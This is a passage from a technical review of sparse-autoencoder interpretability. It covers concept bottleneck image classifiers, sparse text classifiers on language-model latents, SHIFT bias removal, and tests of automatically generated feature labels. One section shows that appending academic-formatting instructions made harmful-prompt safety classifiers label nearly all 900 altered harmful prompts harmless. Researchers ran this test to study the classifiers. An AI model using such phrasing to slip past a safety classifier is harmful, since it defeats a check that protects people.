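M-CBM loses about four points of accuracy on ImageNet relative to the original network, while the label-free bottleneck loses about fourteen. The limit on the NCC lowers DN-CBM's accuracy the most. Rao and colleagues had reported 79.5% on ImageNet with the same CLIP network and no such limit, so most of those decisions must have used many latents at once.

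Naming each concept cost $0.02 and annotating it cost $0.14, for a total of about $12 for the skin-lesion model, $44 for birds and $424 for ImageNet. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time would have been more accurate, but De Santis and colleagues estimate it would have raised the ImageNet annotation cost from $370 to $9,250.

The new predictors were checked against GPT-4.1's labels for test images. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen "present" image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "absent" one.

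| Dataset | Average AUC | Average over the worst tenth of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 90.04% | 79.05% |
| Skin lesions | 80.57% | 66.98% |
| ImageNet | 88.90% | 78.36% |

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4.1, which also produced the training labels, so they can't reveal its mistakes. The label-free model's projection filter likewise can't reveal CLIP's mistakes. The researchers say that the labels are not ground truth and that a high score shows only that a concept is consistent and learnable. If they chose the test images the same way as the training images, the comparison also leaves out the weakly active cases, where a concept's name is most likely to be wrong.

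For birds, GPT-4.1's answers can be compared with human annotations. The two agreed on 69.46% of answers when GPT-4.1 had a grid of reference images, 65.91% without the reference images, and 74.00% when it saw the images one at a time. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes in the human annotations. Because the labels match human judgement about 70% of the time, an AUC of 90% against them doesn't mean that 90% of the concepts are correct.

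The reference images might teach GPT-4.1 what the latent responds to when the name is wrong. De Santis and colleagues replaced five of the 25 reference images with images of a different concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked 23.2% of images with that other concept as "present", compared with 19.8% of ordinary negatives. The difference was not statistically significant, although with 293 such images the test could have missed an effect of several percentage points. They take this as reassurance that GPT-4.1 labels images according to the name. It also means that a wrong name probably makes the new predictor differ from the latent, even though GPT-4.1 sees the latent's own top images.

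Replacing GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5 lowered ImageNet accuracy at the same NCC from 72.18% to 56.76%, and the average AUC fell to 70.97%. InternVL3.5 wrote more generic names, so more of them merged and only 1,768 concepts remained. On birds, the AUC fell almost as far, from 90.04% to 74.49%, but species accuracy fell only from 73.70% to 71.40%. Good annotation therefore matters for accuracy on ImageNet, where a thousand varied classes need many distinct concepts. On birds, much worse concept scores again reduced accuracy only slightly, which the researchers attribute to leakage.

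### Skin tones and blue-gray nests

The skin-lesion model shows how a naming error can become part of the classifier. Several descriptions of skin tone are among its minor reasons for predicting "melanocytic nevus" (an ordinary mole). De Santis and colleagues think the highlighting probably produced these descriptions. Some latents responded to the skin around the mole, and GPT-4.1 probably mistook the highlighting's effect on that skin for a property of the patient's skin.

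In a design that keeps the latent, this would be a false label on an unchanged feature, and renaming the feature would correct it. M-CBM instead collects labels for skin tone and trains a predictor on them. If that works, the label becomes accurate, and the classifier uses skin tone as evidence that a mole is harmless, whether or not the original network did. A dermatologist would want to know this, since a patient's skin tone should not make a suspicious lesion look safer. Renaming the concept would no longer fix the problem, so someone would have to remove it and refit the head.

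The names can also contain several claims at once. In one correct melanoma prediction, the concept that contributed most to the logit was named "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation". It contributed 5.0, and the next concept contributed 1.03. A lesion with irregular blotches but symmetric borders fits only part of this name, and you can't tell from the name how the predictor would score it. The word "atypical" is also close to a diagnosis.

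In another case, the model classified a lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". According to De Santis and colleagues, the lesion had no such nests, and setting the score to zero changed the prediction to the correct class. The correction is useful and shows that this score decided the outcome, but it doesn't show what in the photograph raised the score. The researchers know of no systematic way to tell whether a predictor has learned its concept or something that tends to appear with it. A score of zero is also the training average, so the edit doesn't quite mean "no nests".

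### How well a short name can fit a latent

Replacing latents makes more sense if short names rarely fit them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared latents from several kinds of autoencoder with human annotations of birds and everyday scenes in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. For each attribute, they looked for the single latent whose activity matched it best, then for a set of up to three latents that matched it together. The sets consistently matched better, so autoencoders often split what people see as one attribute across several latents. For example, "striped belly" might need one latent for stripes and another for the belly.

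Even the sets performed much worse than linear classifiers trained on the same CLIP vectors with the human labels. The vectors therefore contain information about the attributes that the individual latents don't isolate. This supports M-CBM's decision to train new linear predictors, although M-CBM has to rely on GPT-4.1 for labels.

A latent can also match an attribute statistically only because that attribute often occurs with another one. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain and a spotted breast. They then measured how often the matched latents switched on for the added attribute and off for the removed one. For one common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird annotations better but responded to these changes much less reliably, so choosing a dictionary by its match alone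 would favor the less reliable ones.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested automatic names for latents without human annotations. A captioning model described each patch of an image, and a language model wrote an explanation of a latent from the captions of five strongly activating images. The language model then used that explanation to predict the latent's activation on every patch of ten other images. Across 27 combinations of dataset, backbone and autoencoder, the average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. All the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents are easy to name. Some of the error comes from the captions, which lose visual detail, but in a small survey of two latents, people who worked from the images did no better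 than the language model.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, describes a latent that is hard to name in a few words. It responds mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to the area around the engine, and its strongest activations are all on Boeing 737s. The obvious name, "rear landing gear", would be wrong for most other aircraft.

### Which network the explanation describes

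The aircraft latent illustrates the drawback of each approach. Suppose the original classifier recognises a 737 partly through this latent. If a designer keeps the latent under the name "rear landing gear", its contribution is real but the explanation is misleading, because landing gear in general would not have had that effect. If the designer instead trains a new predictor on the name, it should respond to rear landing gear on any aircraft. The name is then more accurate, but the feature no longer distinguishes 737s, so the head must rely on other evidence. The new explanation may describe the new model well without explaining how the original one recognised the aircraft.

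Keeping the latents makes it possible to explain the original network's own logits. If w holds the original head's weights for a class and β its bias, then applying that head to the autoencoder's reconstruction gives

w·â + β = (w·b + β) + Σₖ aₖ(w·dₖ),

where b is the autoencoder's constant vector and aₖ is the activation of latent k. Each latent's contribution is its activation times w·dₖ, and nobody has to fit a new head. For ImageNet, the autoencoder of De Santis and colleagues recovered 96.6% of the network's accuracy after pruning, so this account would be nearly complete. It would also be long, with about 39 latents active on an average image, and each would still need a name that someone has tested.

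M-CBM's explanations are shorter, but they describe a different classifier, which De Santis and colleagues present as an interpretable approximation of the original network. At an NCC of 5, the two differ by about four points in accuracy on ImageNet, so they must disagree on at least that share of the images, and probably more. Even where they agree, the head's weights apply to new predictors, so they can't be used to measure how much the original network relied on anything.

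This is not a problem for someone willing to use M-CBM in place of the original network, because its explanations concern the model that makes the decisions. They would still need to check whether the predictors detect what their names describe, and masking or blurring tests like those on the birds could help. For an audit of a network already in use, the latents are the better starting point. The new predictors could still help check the names. If the "yellow fruit" latent is active on a photograph but the corresponding predictor does not detect yellow fruit, the label may be wrong.

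The choice of annotator matters for the same reason. Using the same ImageNet network, GPT-4.1 produced a bottleneck with 2,648 concepts and InternVL3.5 produced one with 1,768. The two bottlenecks can give different reasons for the same photograph.

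## Sparse classifiers on language-model features

A text classifier can also use sparse-autoencoder latents. Researchers have published autoencoders for several open language models, and websites such as Neuronpedia offer automatically generated labels for many of their latents. Someone building a classifier can therefore choose some latents, fit a small head on them and read the existing labels.

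### From tokens to a short list of latents

A language model computes an activation vector for every token, so an autoencoder produces a separate set of latent values at each token. A classifier needs one set for the whole text, which can be the values at the last token, or each latent's maximum or sum over all tokens. Suppose a latent that responds to animals has the value 1.2 on "vet", 3.0 on "dog" and zero elsewhere in the sentence "The vet examined the dog yesterday". Its value at the last token is 0, its maximum is 3.0 and its sum is 4.2. The last token is a better choice than this example suggests, because the model carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the final activation vector can reflect the whole text.

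Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used the last token in most of their experiments. For each yes-or-no task, they ranked every latent i by the difference between its average values in the two classes:

Δᵢ = |average of zᵢ over "yes" texts − average of zᵢ over "no" texts|.

They kept the k latents with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128 from a dictionary of up to a million, and fitted a logistic regression,

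P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)),

with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. This is a sparse head for two classes, and with k = 16 a person can read every label.

The ranking favours latents with large values. A latent that is always 0 on "no" texts and 1 on "yes" texts separates the classes perfectly but has a Δ of 1. A latent that averages 20 in one class and 22 in the other has a Δ of 2 and ranks higher, even if its values in the two classes overlap heavily.

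### Latents against dense probes

If a concept has its own latent, a classifier should need only a few examples to find it, and noisy training data should do less harm. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this prediction on 113 datasets, with tasks that included recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and the names of basketball players. They ran most experiments on layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

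The researchers compared the latent classifiers with dense probes, which are classifiers fitted directly to the activation vector. The five kinds of dense probe were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They did this once with only the dense probes and once with the latent classifiers added. The difference in test AUC measures what the latents would add for someone who already has dense probes.

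With plenty of balanced training data, validation favoured a latent classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding these classifiers slightly lowered the average test result. The researchers then made the tasks harder by

- cutting the training data to as few as two examples,
- varying the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and
- flipping up to half of the training labels.

On average, the latents did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better than the latents.

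Pooling over tokens made the latents look better for a while. Classifiers on last-token latents had beaten the dense baseline on only 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised that share to 19.6%. But the dense baseline still read only the last token, so the researchers gave it a way to use the others. Their new probe computes

score = Σₜ αₜ (xₜ·v), where αₜ = e^(xₜ·q) / Σₛ e^(xₛ·q).

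Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. Training fits q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and v, which determines what the probe extracts from it. When this probe was included in the comparison, the latents performed best on 8.7% of datasets. More than half of their apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

### Why other studies found an advantage

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They tested the classifiers on several other synthetic sets and one written by people, and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. With the maximum over tokens, latents did about as well as raw activations on synthetic prompts, or slightly better. On the prompts written by people, raw activations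 at the last token did better. Latents had the clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or written in encodings such as base64, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a broader advantage on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and used every latent in the dictionary. For toxic comments in five languages, this gave F1 scores of about 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for the dense probe.

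| Study | Combining tokens | Latents available to the head | Dense baseline | Result for latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last token, or maximum | 16 or 128 | Last token, or learned weights over tokens | No consistent gain |
| Bricken and colleagues | Last token, or maximum | All, with a penalty that favours few | Last token, or maximum of each dimension | Mixed, best on translated and encoded prompts |
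| Gallifant and colleagues | Sum, then yes or no | All, up to 131,000 | Last token | Usually better |

Gallifant and colleagues compared latents taken from the whole text with a dense probe that used one token. A similar comparison in Kantamneni and colleagues' work briefly favoured the latents. Bricken and colleagues did pool the raw activations, but took the maximum of each dimension separately. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly, probably because a single dimension of the activation vector has no special meaning.

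The baseline may not fully explain why the studies disagree. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that Kantamneni's and Gallifant's teams both examined pooling, so its presence in one study can't account for the disagreement. The studies also differ in their tasks, selection of latents and classifiers. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a stronger baseline clearly matters within Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, but that finding the cause of the difference between studies would require a matched experiment. It would hold the model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed while varying one of the other choices at a time. Kantamneni and colleagues have already partly tested one such choice, turning latents into yes-or-no values. They tried it with pooled latents and got worse results.

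Gallifant and colleagues' most accurate set-up is the least like a sparse head. Its penalty shrinks weights without making them zero, so a person would have to read thousands of labels. A short list of latents chosen by Δ usually scored lower than the full set, although it scored higher on average across layers and pairs of training and test languages.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned dense probe when the target is known. They consider an autoencoder more useful for exploring many questions with one reusable vocabulary of features. Such exploration depends much more on the feature labels than classification does.

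### Labels of the most predictive latents

Kantamneni and colleagues examined this vocabulary by searching 128 latents per dataset for the one that best predicted the answer. The language model GPT-4o then wrote a label for that latent.

| Task | Label of the best latent | AUC | Researchers' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text mentions a living room | "references to specific rooms in a house, particularly living rooms and parlors" | 0.999 | Label fits the task |
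| Place is in Italy | "names of researchers and scientific authors" | 0.989 | Label is wrong or incomplete |
| Headline dates from the Obama administration | "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations or identifiers" | 0.782 | Latent may be spurious |
| Text was written by an AI | "statistical or numerical data and measurements" | 0.816 | Latent may be spurious |
| News article belongs to a given topic (three tasks) | "sections of text related to mathematical or programming notation and expressions" | 0.988–0.991 | Latent tracks the length of the text |

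The table shows selected cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often labels are wrong. Picking the most predictive of 128 latents may also produce more odd cases than a random sample would.

In English, the living-room latent behaves as a user of a sparse head would hope, but it is inactive on the French phrase for "living room", a limit its label omits. A label can also be relevant to a task because it describes the opposite class. For example, the best latent for recognising male historical figures responds to references to women, so its weight should be negative.

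The Italian latent is labeled as representing scientific authors, but it separates Italian places from others almost perfectly. It probably responds to Italian things in general and got its label because the examples shown to GPT-4o contained many Italian researchers. Someone who trusted the label would delete this latent as irrelevant and lose the best evidence for the task.

The label of the latent used for the Obama headlines could be right. Numbers may have been more or less common in headlines from those years, in which case the latent predicts the answer for a reason that would fail on other headlines. The Italian and Obama labels both seem unrelated to their tasks, so the labels alone don't show whether a latent is mislabeled and needs a new label, or relies on a pattern like this and should be removed. To find out, someone has to look at what activates the latent on the texts in question.

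Kantamneni and colleagues did this for the latent used to detect AI-written text and found both problems. The latent responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation, not to statistics. In the dataset, AI-written texts more often end with a full stop and human texts with a space. Someone who read only the label might have concluded that AI-written text contains a different amount of data. The news latent is similar. A single latent's value could hardly identify three different topics so well through their content, and the latent's label mentions neither the topics nor length.

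A dense probe could also expose the punctuation problem. When the researchers ran the logistic regression for AI-written text over about 2.8 million tokens of other text, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation. Splitting a classifier into labelled latents lets researchers look for several such problems separately.

Some mismatches come from errors in the dataset. One latent appears to respond to ungrammatical text, and it was active on many sentences labeled correct in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, including "He will can go". When three language models labeled 1,000 CoLA sentences, their majority label differed from the dataset's on 25%. On those sentences, the single latent matched the majority label better than the dense probe did.

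The team also tried using labels to prune latents. For three tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the eight latents with the largest Δ, and OpenAI's o1 model ranked the labels by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on altered test texts by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for a question-answering task, but pruning failed for recognising politicians. In the living-room task, however, the lowest-ranked latent, whose label was about scientific experiments and laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC on the French texts, at 0.648 compared with 0.640 for the living-room latent. The difference is tiny, and the researchers suggest that the label may be incomplete or the test texts may have some quirk that the latent detects.

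Two labels for the same latent can also differ. GPT-4o described the best latent for recognising clickbait as responding to events, activities or items in particular places. In the living-room experiment, Claude had described it as responding to places and attractions, particularly in travel and tourism. Both descriptions mention places, but neither explains why the latent identifies clickbait with an AUC of 0.967.

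### A spurious latent tested on new prompts

Bricken and colleagues found a spurious latent in their biology classifier by looking at the prompts that activated its most important latents. The spurious latent had a large weight towards "harmless" and responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. In the synthetic data, most prompts with such instructions were harmless.

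To test this reading, they took 300 harmful prompts that the classifiers had recognised and made three versions of each, with different endings about academic formatting. Both the latent classifier and the dense probe labelled nearly all of these 900 prompts harmless. For comparison, they used the dense probe's largest weights to search for endings. This produced polite phrases of thanks, which changed few predictions. The comparison makes the test stronger than Wong and colleagues' experiment with the word "christianity", because it shows that not just any extra sentence would have had the same effect.

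Removing the latent and retraining made the classifier worse on most of the test sets and made no difference on the human prompts. Several of the synthetic sets contained the same correlation, so the latent was helping there for the wrong reason. Someone looking only at ordinary test accuracy would have had reason to keep the latent. The benefit of removing a spurious feature shows up only on data where the accidental correlation doesn't hold.

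### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The method lets a person inspect the features behind a classifier and delete those irrelevant to the task. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could do equally well on it by learning profession, gender or both. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

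The classifier was a dense linear layer on token-averaged activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT uses autoencoders for the components of every layer to look for a short list of latents inside the network, rather than sparsifying the head.

The first step estimates how much each latent matters. If m is the classifier's loss on a biography and a is a latent's activation, the effect of removing the latent is

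effect = m(with a set to 0) − m(unchanged).

Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the network for each latent. Marks and colleagues instead averaged the gradient of m at ten points between 0 and a, and multiplied it by the change, 0 − a. For example, if a is 2 and the average gradient is −0.3, each unit of activation lowers the loss by an average of 0.3, so removing the latent should raise the loss by about 0.6. The researchers summed these effects over tokens and averaged them over biographies, and 67 latents exceeded their threshold.

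They then examined each of the 67 latents, looking at passages from a general collection of text where it was most active and at the words whose predicted probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession. One of these responds to words about women in biographies and makes "husband" and "née" more likely to come next. The 12 they kept include one that responds to "nurse" and "RN". Finally, they set the 55 to zero and, as an optional step, retrained the linear layer on the same biased biographies.

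| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Bottleneck with 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
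| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is the share of people whose gender matches the classifier's answer, and a classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%. The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After SHIFT and retraining, it recognised professions as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without additional labelled biographies. Marks and colleagues chose latents by their own judgement, which worked as well overall as choosing 55 latents with the help of gender labels, and better for the worst group.

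The keyword bottleneck scores each biography by its similarity to words such as "hospital", "tenure" and "sabbatical". None of the 20 keywords names a gender, but the classifier's answers still matched gender 60.1% of the time. This looks like leakage, since any trace of gender in the scores helped to fit the training data and a linear layer could use it.

### What SHIFT needs from the labels

Labels can be less precise for SHIFT than for an explanation of one biography, because the reader only has to decide whether a latent is relevant to the task. That decision is the same whether the latent responds to "she", to women's names or to both, so a label that is too narrow or too broad can still lead to the right decision.

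If the reader wrongly deletes a nursing latent, the classifier loses some evidence, but retraining can shift weight to what remains. If the reader instead keeps a gender latent because it is mislabelled, for example as "hospital staff", the bias survives, and retraining may strengthen it because gender still predicts every answer in the training set. In this experiment, gender accuracy fell slightly after retraining, from 54.0% to 52.0%, which suggests that little usable information about gender was left.

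The conditions were favourable, partly because gender shows up in pronouns and first names, which are easy to recognise in a list of examples. Annotators, mostly machine-learning researchers, rated the interpretability of the most influential latents for this task at 81.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 52.8 for random latents and 36.0 for the most influential neurons. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

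They also saw what activates each latent and how it affects the model's predictions, which is more information than a one-line label gives. The good result is therefore stronger evidence for careful reading by a person than for automatic labels like the one for the Italian latent. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as usable when nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance, but here they had built the gender bias into the training set themselves. Someone who doesn't expect a particular bias might find borderline latents harder to judge.

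### Benchmark versions of SHIFT

Later work reused the profession classifier, mostly to compare autoencoders. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) maps the latents behind it with a general autoencoder and with one fine-tuned for a specialised subject. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the whole procedure. In one version, a second probe, trained to predict gender, determines which latents to delete, so neither a person nor a language model has to judge any labels. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, includes this version under the name spurious correlation removal. Its score is

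S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on the intended task, A_abl is its accuracy after the deletion and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on that task. Applied to the profession accuracies of Marks and colleagues, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, before retraining.

The automated score measures whether an autoencoder puts gender and profession in separate latents. It provides no information about the labels, because the gender probe identifies the gender latents instead of a person reading their labels. It also requires gender annotations, which SHIFT was meant to avoid.

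The score is a poor measure of autoencoders too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, so the correct dictionary was known. With ten latents deleted, a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 deleted, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores (rank correlation −0.64). One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for the unwanted signal, so deleting a larger, fixed number also removes useful latents. A person using SHIFT, though, can stop when no irrelevant latents are left.

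Chanin advises against using the score, but *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), published six months later, still reports it, without retraining the probe after the deletion. Chanin's audit doesn't undermine the accuracies that Marks and colleagues measured on balanced biographies, but it means that high benchmark scores are weak evidence that SHIFT would work elsewhere. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113-dataset test. It checks how well a few latents predict known answers, and it also ignores the latents' labels.

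## Tests of automatic labels for language-model features

Researchers found the misleading labels inside fitted text classifiers by looking at one feature at a time. But an autoencoder can have a million latents, so testing its labels must be automated. In all the common procedures, a model that has read only the label predicts what the feature will do, and researchers compare the prediction with the network's actual behaviour.

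### Predicting activations from a label

OpenAI scored its labels for GPT-2 neurons by simulation. GPT-4 used a label and a passage to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels scored at least 0.8.

Huang and colleagues showed that even a high simulation score is weak evidence that a label is true. Each score came from ten passages, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would nearly always get a perfect score, although half of it is false. Among the 300 high-scoring labels that the team tested on purpose-written sentences, the correlation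 between simulation score and accuracy was −0.1. All 300 scored at least 0.8, so a strong correlation was unlikely, but nobody could have used the scores to pick out the good labels in this group.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* replaced simulation with simpler tasks. In detection, a judge model reads the label and decides which of several texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. A label that names the right words but the wrong context can pass fuzzing and fail detection, so it helps to use both. With Llama 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 features cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation. People also rated how well 81 labels described particular texts. Their ratings correlated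 at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

A good score shows that a label fits a feature, but not that the feature is a natural unit of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines were competitive with a fully trained autoencoder on four common evaluation measures.

### A label that fits every top example

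EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to show the two ways a label can be wrong. Suppose the feature's label is "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", and a researcher checks 1,000 texts.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matches the label | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Text does not match the label | 62 | 898 | 960 |
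| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

When used to predict whether the feature is active, the label has a precision of 95% (38/40) and a recall of 38% (38/100). It is nearly always right when it predicts activity, but it misses most of the texts that activate the feature. If "don't stop" produces the strongest activations, the top 20 examples will all contain it, and the label will fit all of them. The 62 texts with "won't stop" will be further down the list, where someone who checks only the top 20 won't see them. A sparse head still multiplies the feature's value on those texts by the feature's weight.

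*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* tested labels for more than 500 features on texts from every tenth of the activation range. Labels written from the top examples were better at ruling out inactive texts than labels written from examples across the whole range. But they missed more of the texts with weak activations, which scoring on top examples alone would not have shown. Some of the labels written from the whole range were too broad to mean much.

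The broader label "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall for this feature but poor precision, because it also matches "stop the car", which doesn't activate the feature. Testing the label on activating texts can't reveal this mistake, and testing it on random texts rarely does, as with the pet neuron labelled "animal".

EleutherAI tried generation scoring, in which a language model reads a label and writes ten texts that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 labels, the texts failed to activate it. The writing model may be responsible for some of these failures, but many labels probably omit a condition that the feature requires.

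### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses a neuron as its label suggests. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", a model answers 2024. They run the model on the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, record the activation of a neuron labelled "years", and insert that value into the first run. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

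They applied such swaps to groups of GPT-2 neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. The tasks included converting miles, changing a verb's tense and naming a capital city. Neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons whose measured activity closely followed the concept had far more effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect of the whole layer, so the network contained relevant neurons that selection by label had missed.

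The team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. A neuron with a true label would therefore fail this test if many other neurons carried the same information. For someone reading a sparse head, this failure matters less than a label that misstates when the feature is active, because the head's weights already determine how each feature affects the class score.

### The same sentence in two scripts

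Most tests use texts much like those that produced the label. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) instead kept the meaning of each text fixed and changed the language and script. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple program can convert one into the other without losing anything. A feature that responds to "political leaders" should respond to the same text in either alphabet.

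The study used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Karne ran each version through Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer language model. At each layer, Karne recorded which of an autoencoder's 16,384 latents were active on the final token.

Karne tested a latent on a sentence only if the latent was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The two versions differ in language, script and wording, so a latent active on both probably responds to something in the meaning. Karne took the latents' labels from Neuronpedia and used a language model to remove latents whose labels were about spelling, formatting or a particular language. At layer 53 this left 555 latents and 1,392 latent-sentence pairs. The miss rate is the share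 of these pairs in which the latent was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed text in Serbian Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as text in Serbian Latin (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). One latent, labelled "political leaders", was active on a sentence about Hu encouraging developing countries in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The order of the columns matches how common each form probably is in training data. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in a large web archive, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%. Serbian websites use the Latin alphabet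 more often than Cyrillic.

The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to how the latents were selected. Every latent had already been active on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so the English paraphrase and the Russian original reword texts that had activated it. Neither Serbian version had this advantage, so Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is still fair.

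The model may also have represented the content despite a miss. Karne notes that a more general latent may be active instead of the missing one. The missing latent could also have been active earlier in the sentence, since the test reads only the final token. A classifier that pools over all tokens might recover some of these cases, but one that reads only the last token would lose that latent's contribution.

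The most important qualification comes from 60 misses that Karne checked by hand. The label described the latent's top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence contained what the label named, even partly, in only 58%. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" missed a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In such cases the latent's inactivity in Serbian fits the label, and its activity in English and Russian needs explaining. The 34.6% therefore mixes cases where the latent stayed inactive although the sentence contained what its label names with cases where the label describes only part of what activates the latent. One person made these judgements, knowing which script each latent had missed.

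The labels have little influence on the miss rates, because they only determine which latents stay in the test. Karne got similar rates without that filter, and using labels from Gemini instead of Claude gave almost the same ratio between the alphabets (1.36). The study measures how consistently features respond. Better wording can't make a feature respond to Cyrillic, but it could warn the reader. For example, "political leaders, less reliably in Serbian" would be a more faithful label than "political leaders".

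### 101 features called "plural nouns"

A label can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found only 235 different labels among those that Marks and colleagues had written by hand for 722 features of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other.

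Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits of information. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among 2^2.85, or about seven, features.

The experts' notes record differences that the short labels left out, describing some "plural nouns" features as active in scientific contexts, some in algebra and others in several languages. Suppose a head that recognises scientific articles uses two of these features. Feature A is active on plural nouns anywhere and has a weight of −0.6, while feature B is active on them only in scientific writing and has a weight of 0.8.

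| Text | Value of A | Value of B | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Physics abstract | 2 | 2 | −1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

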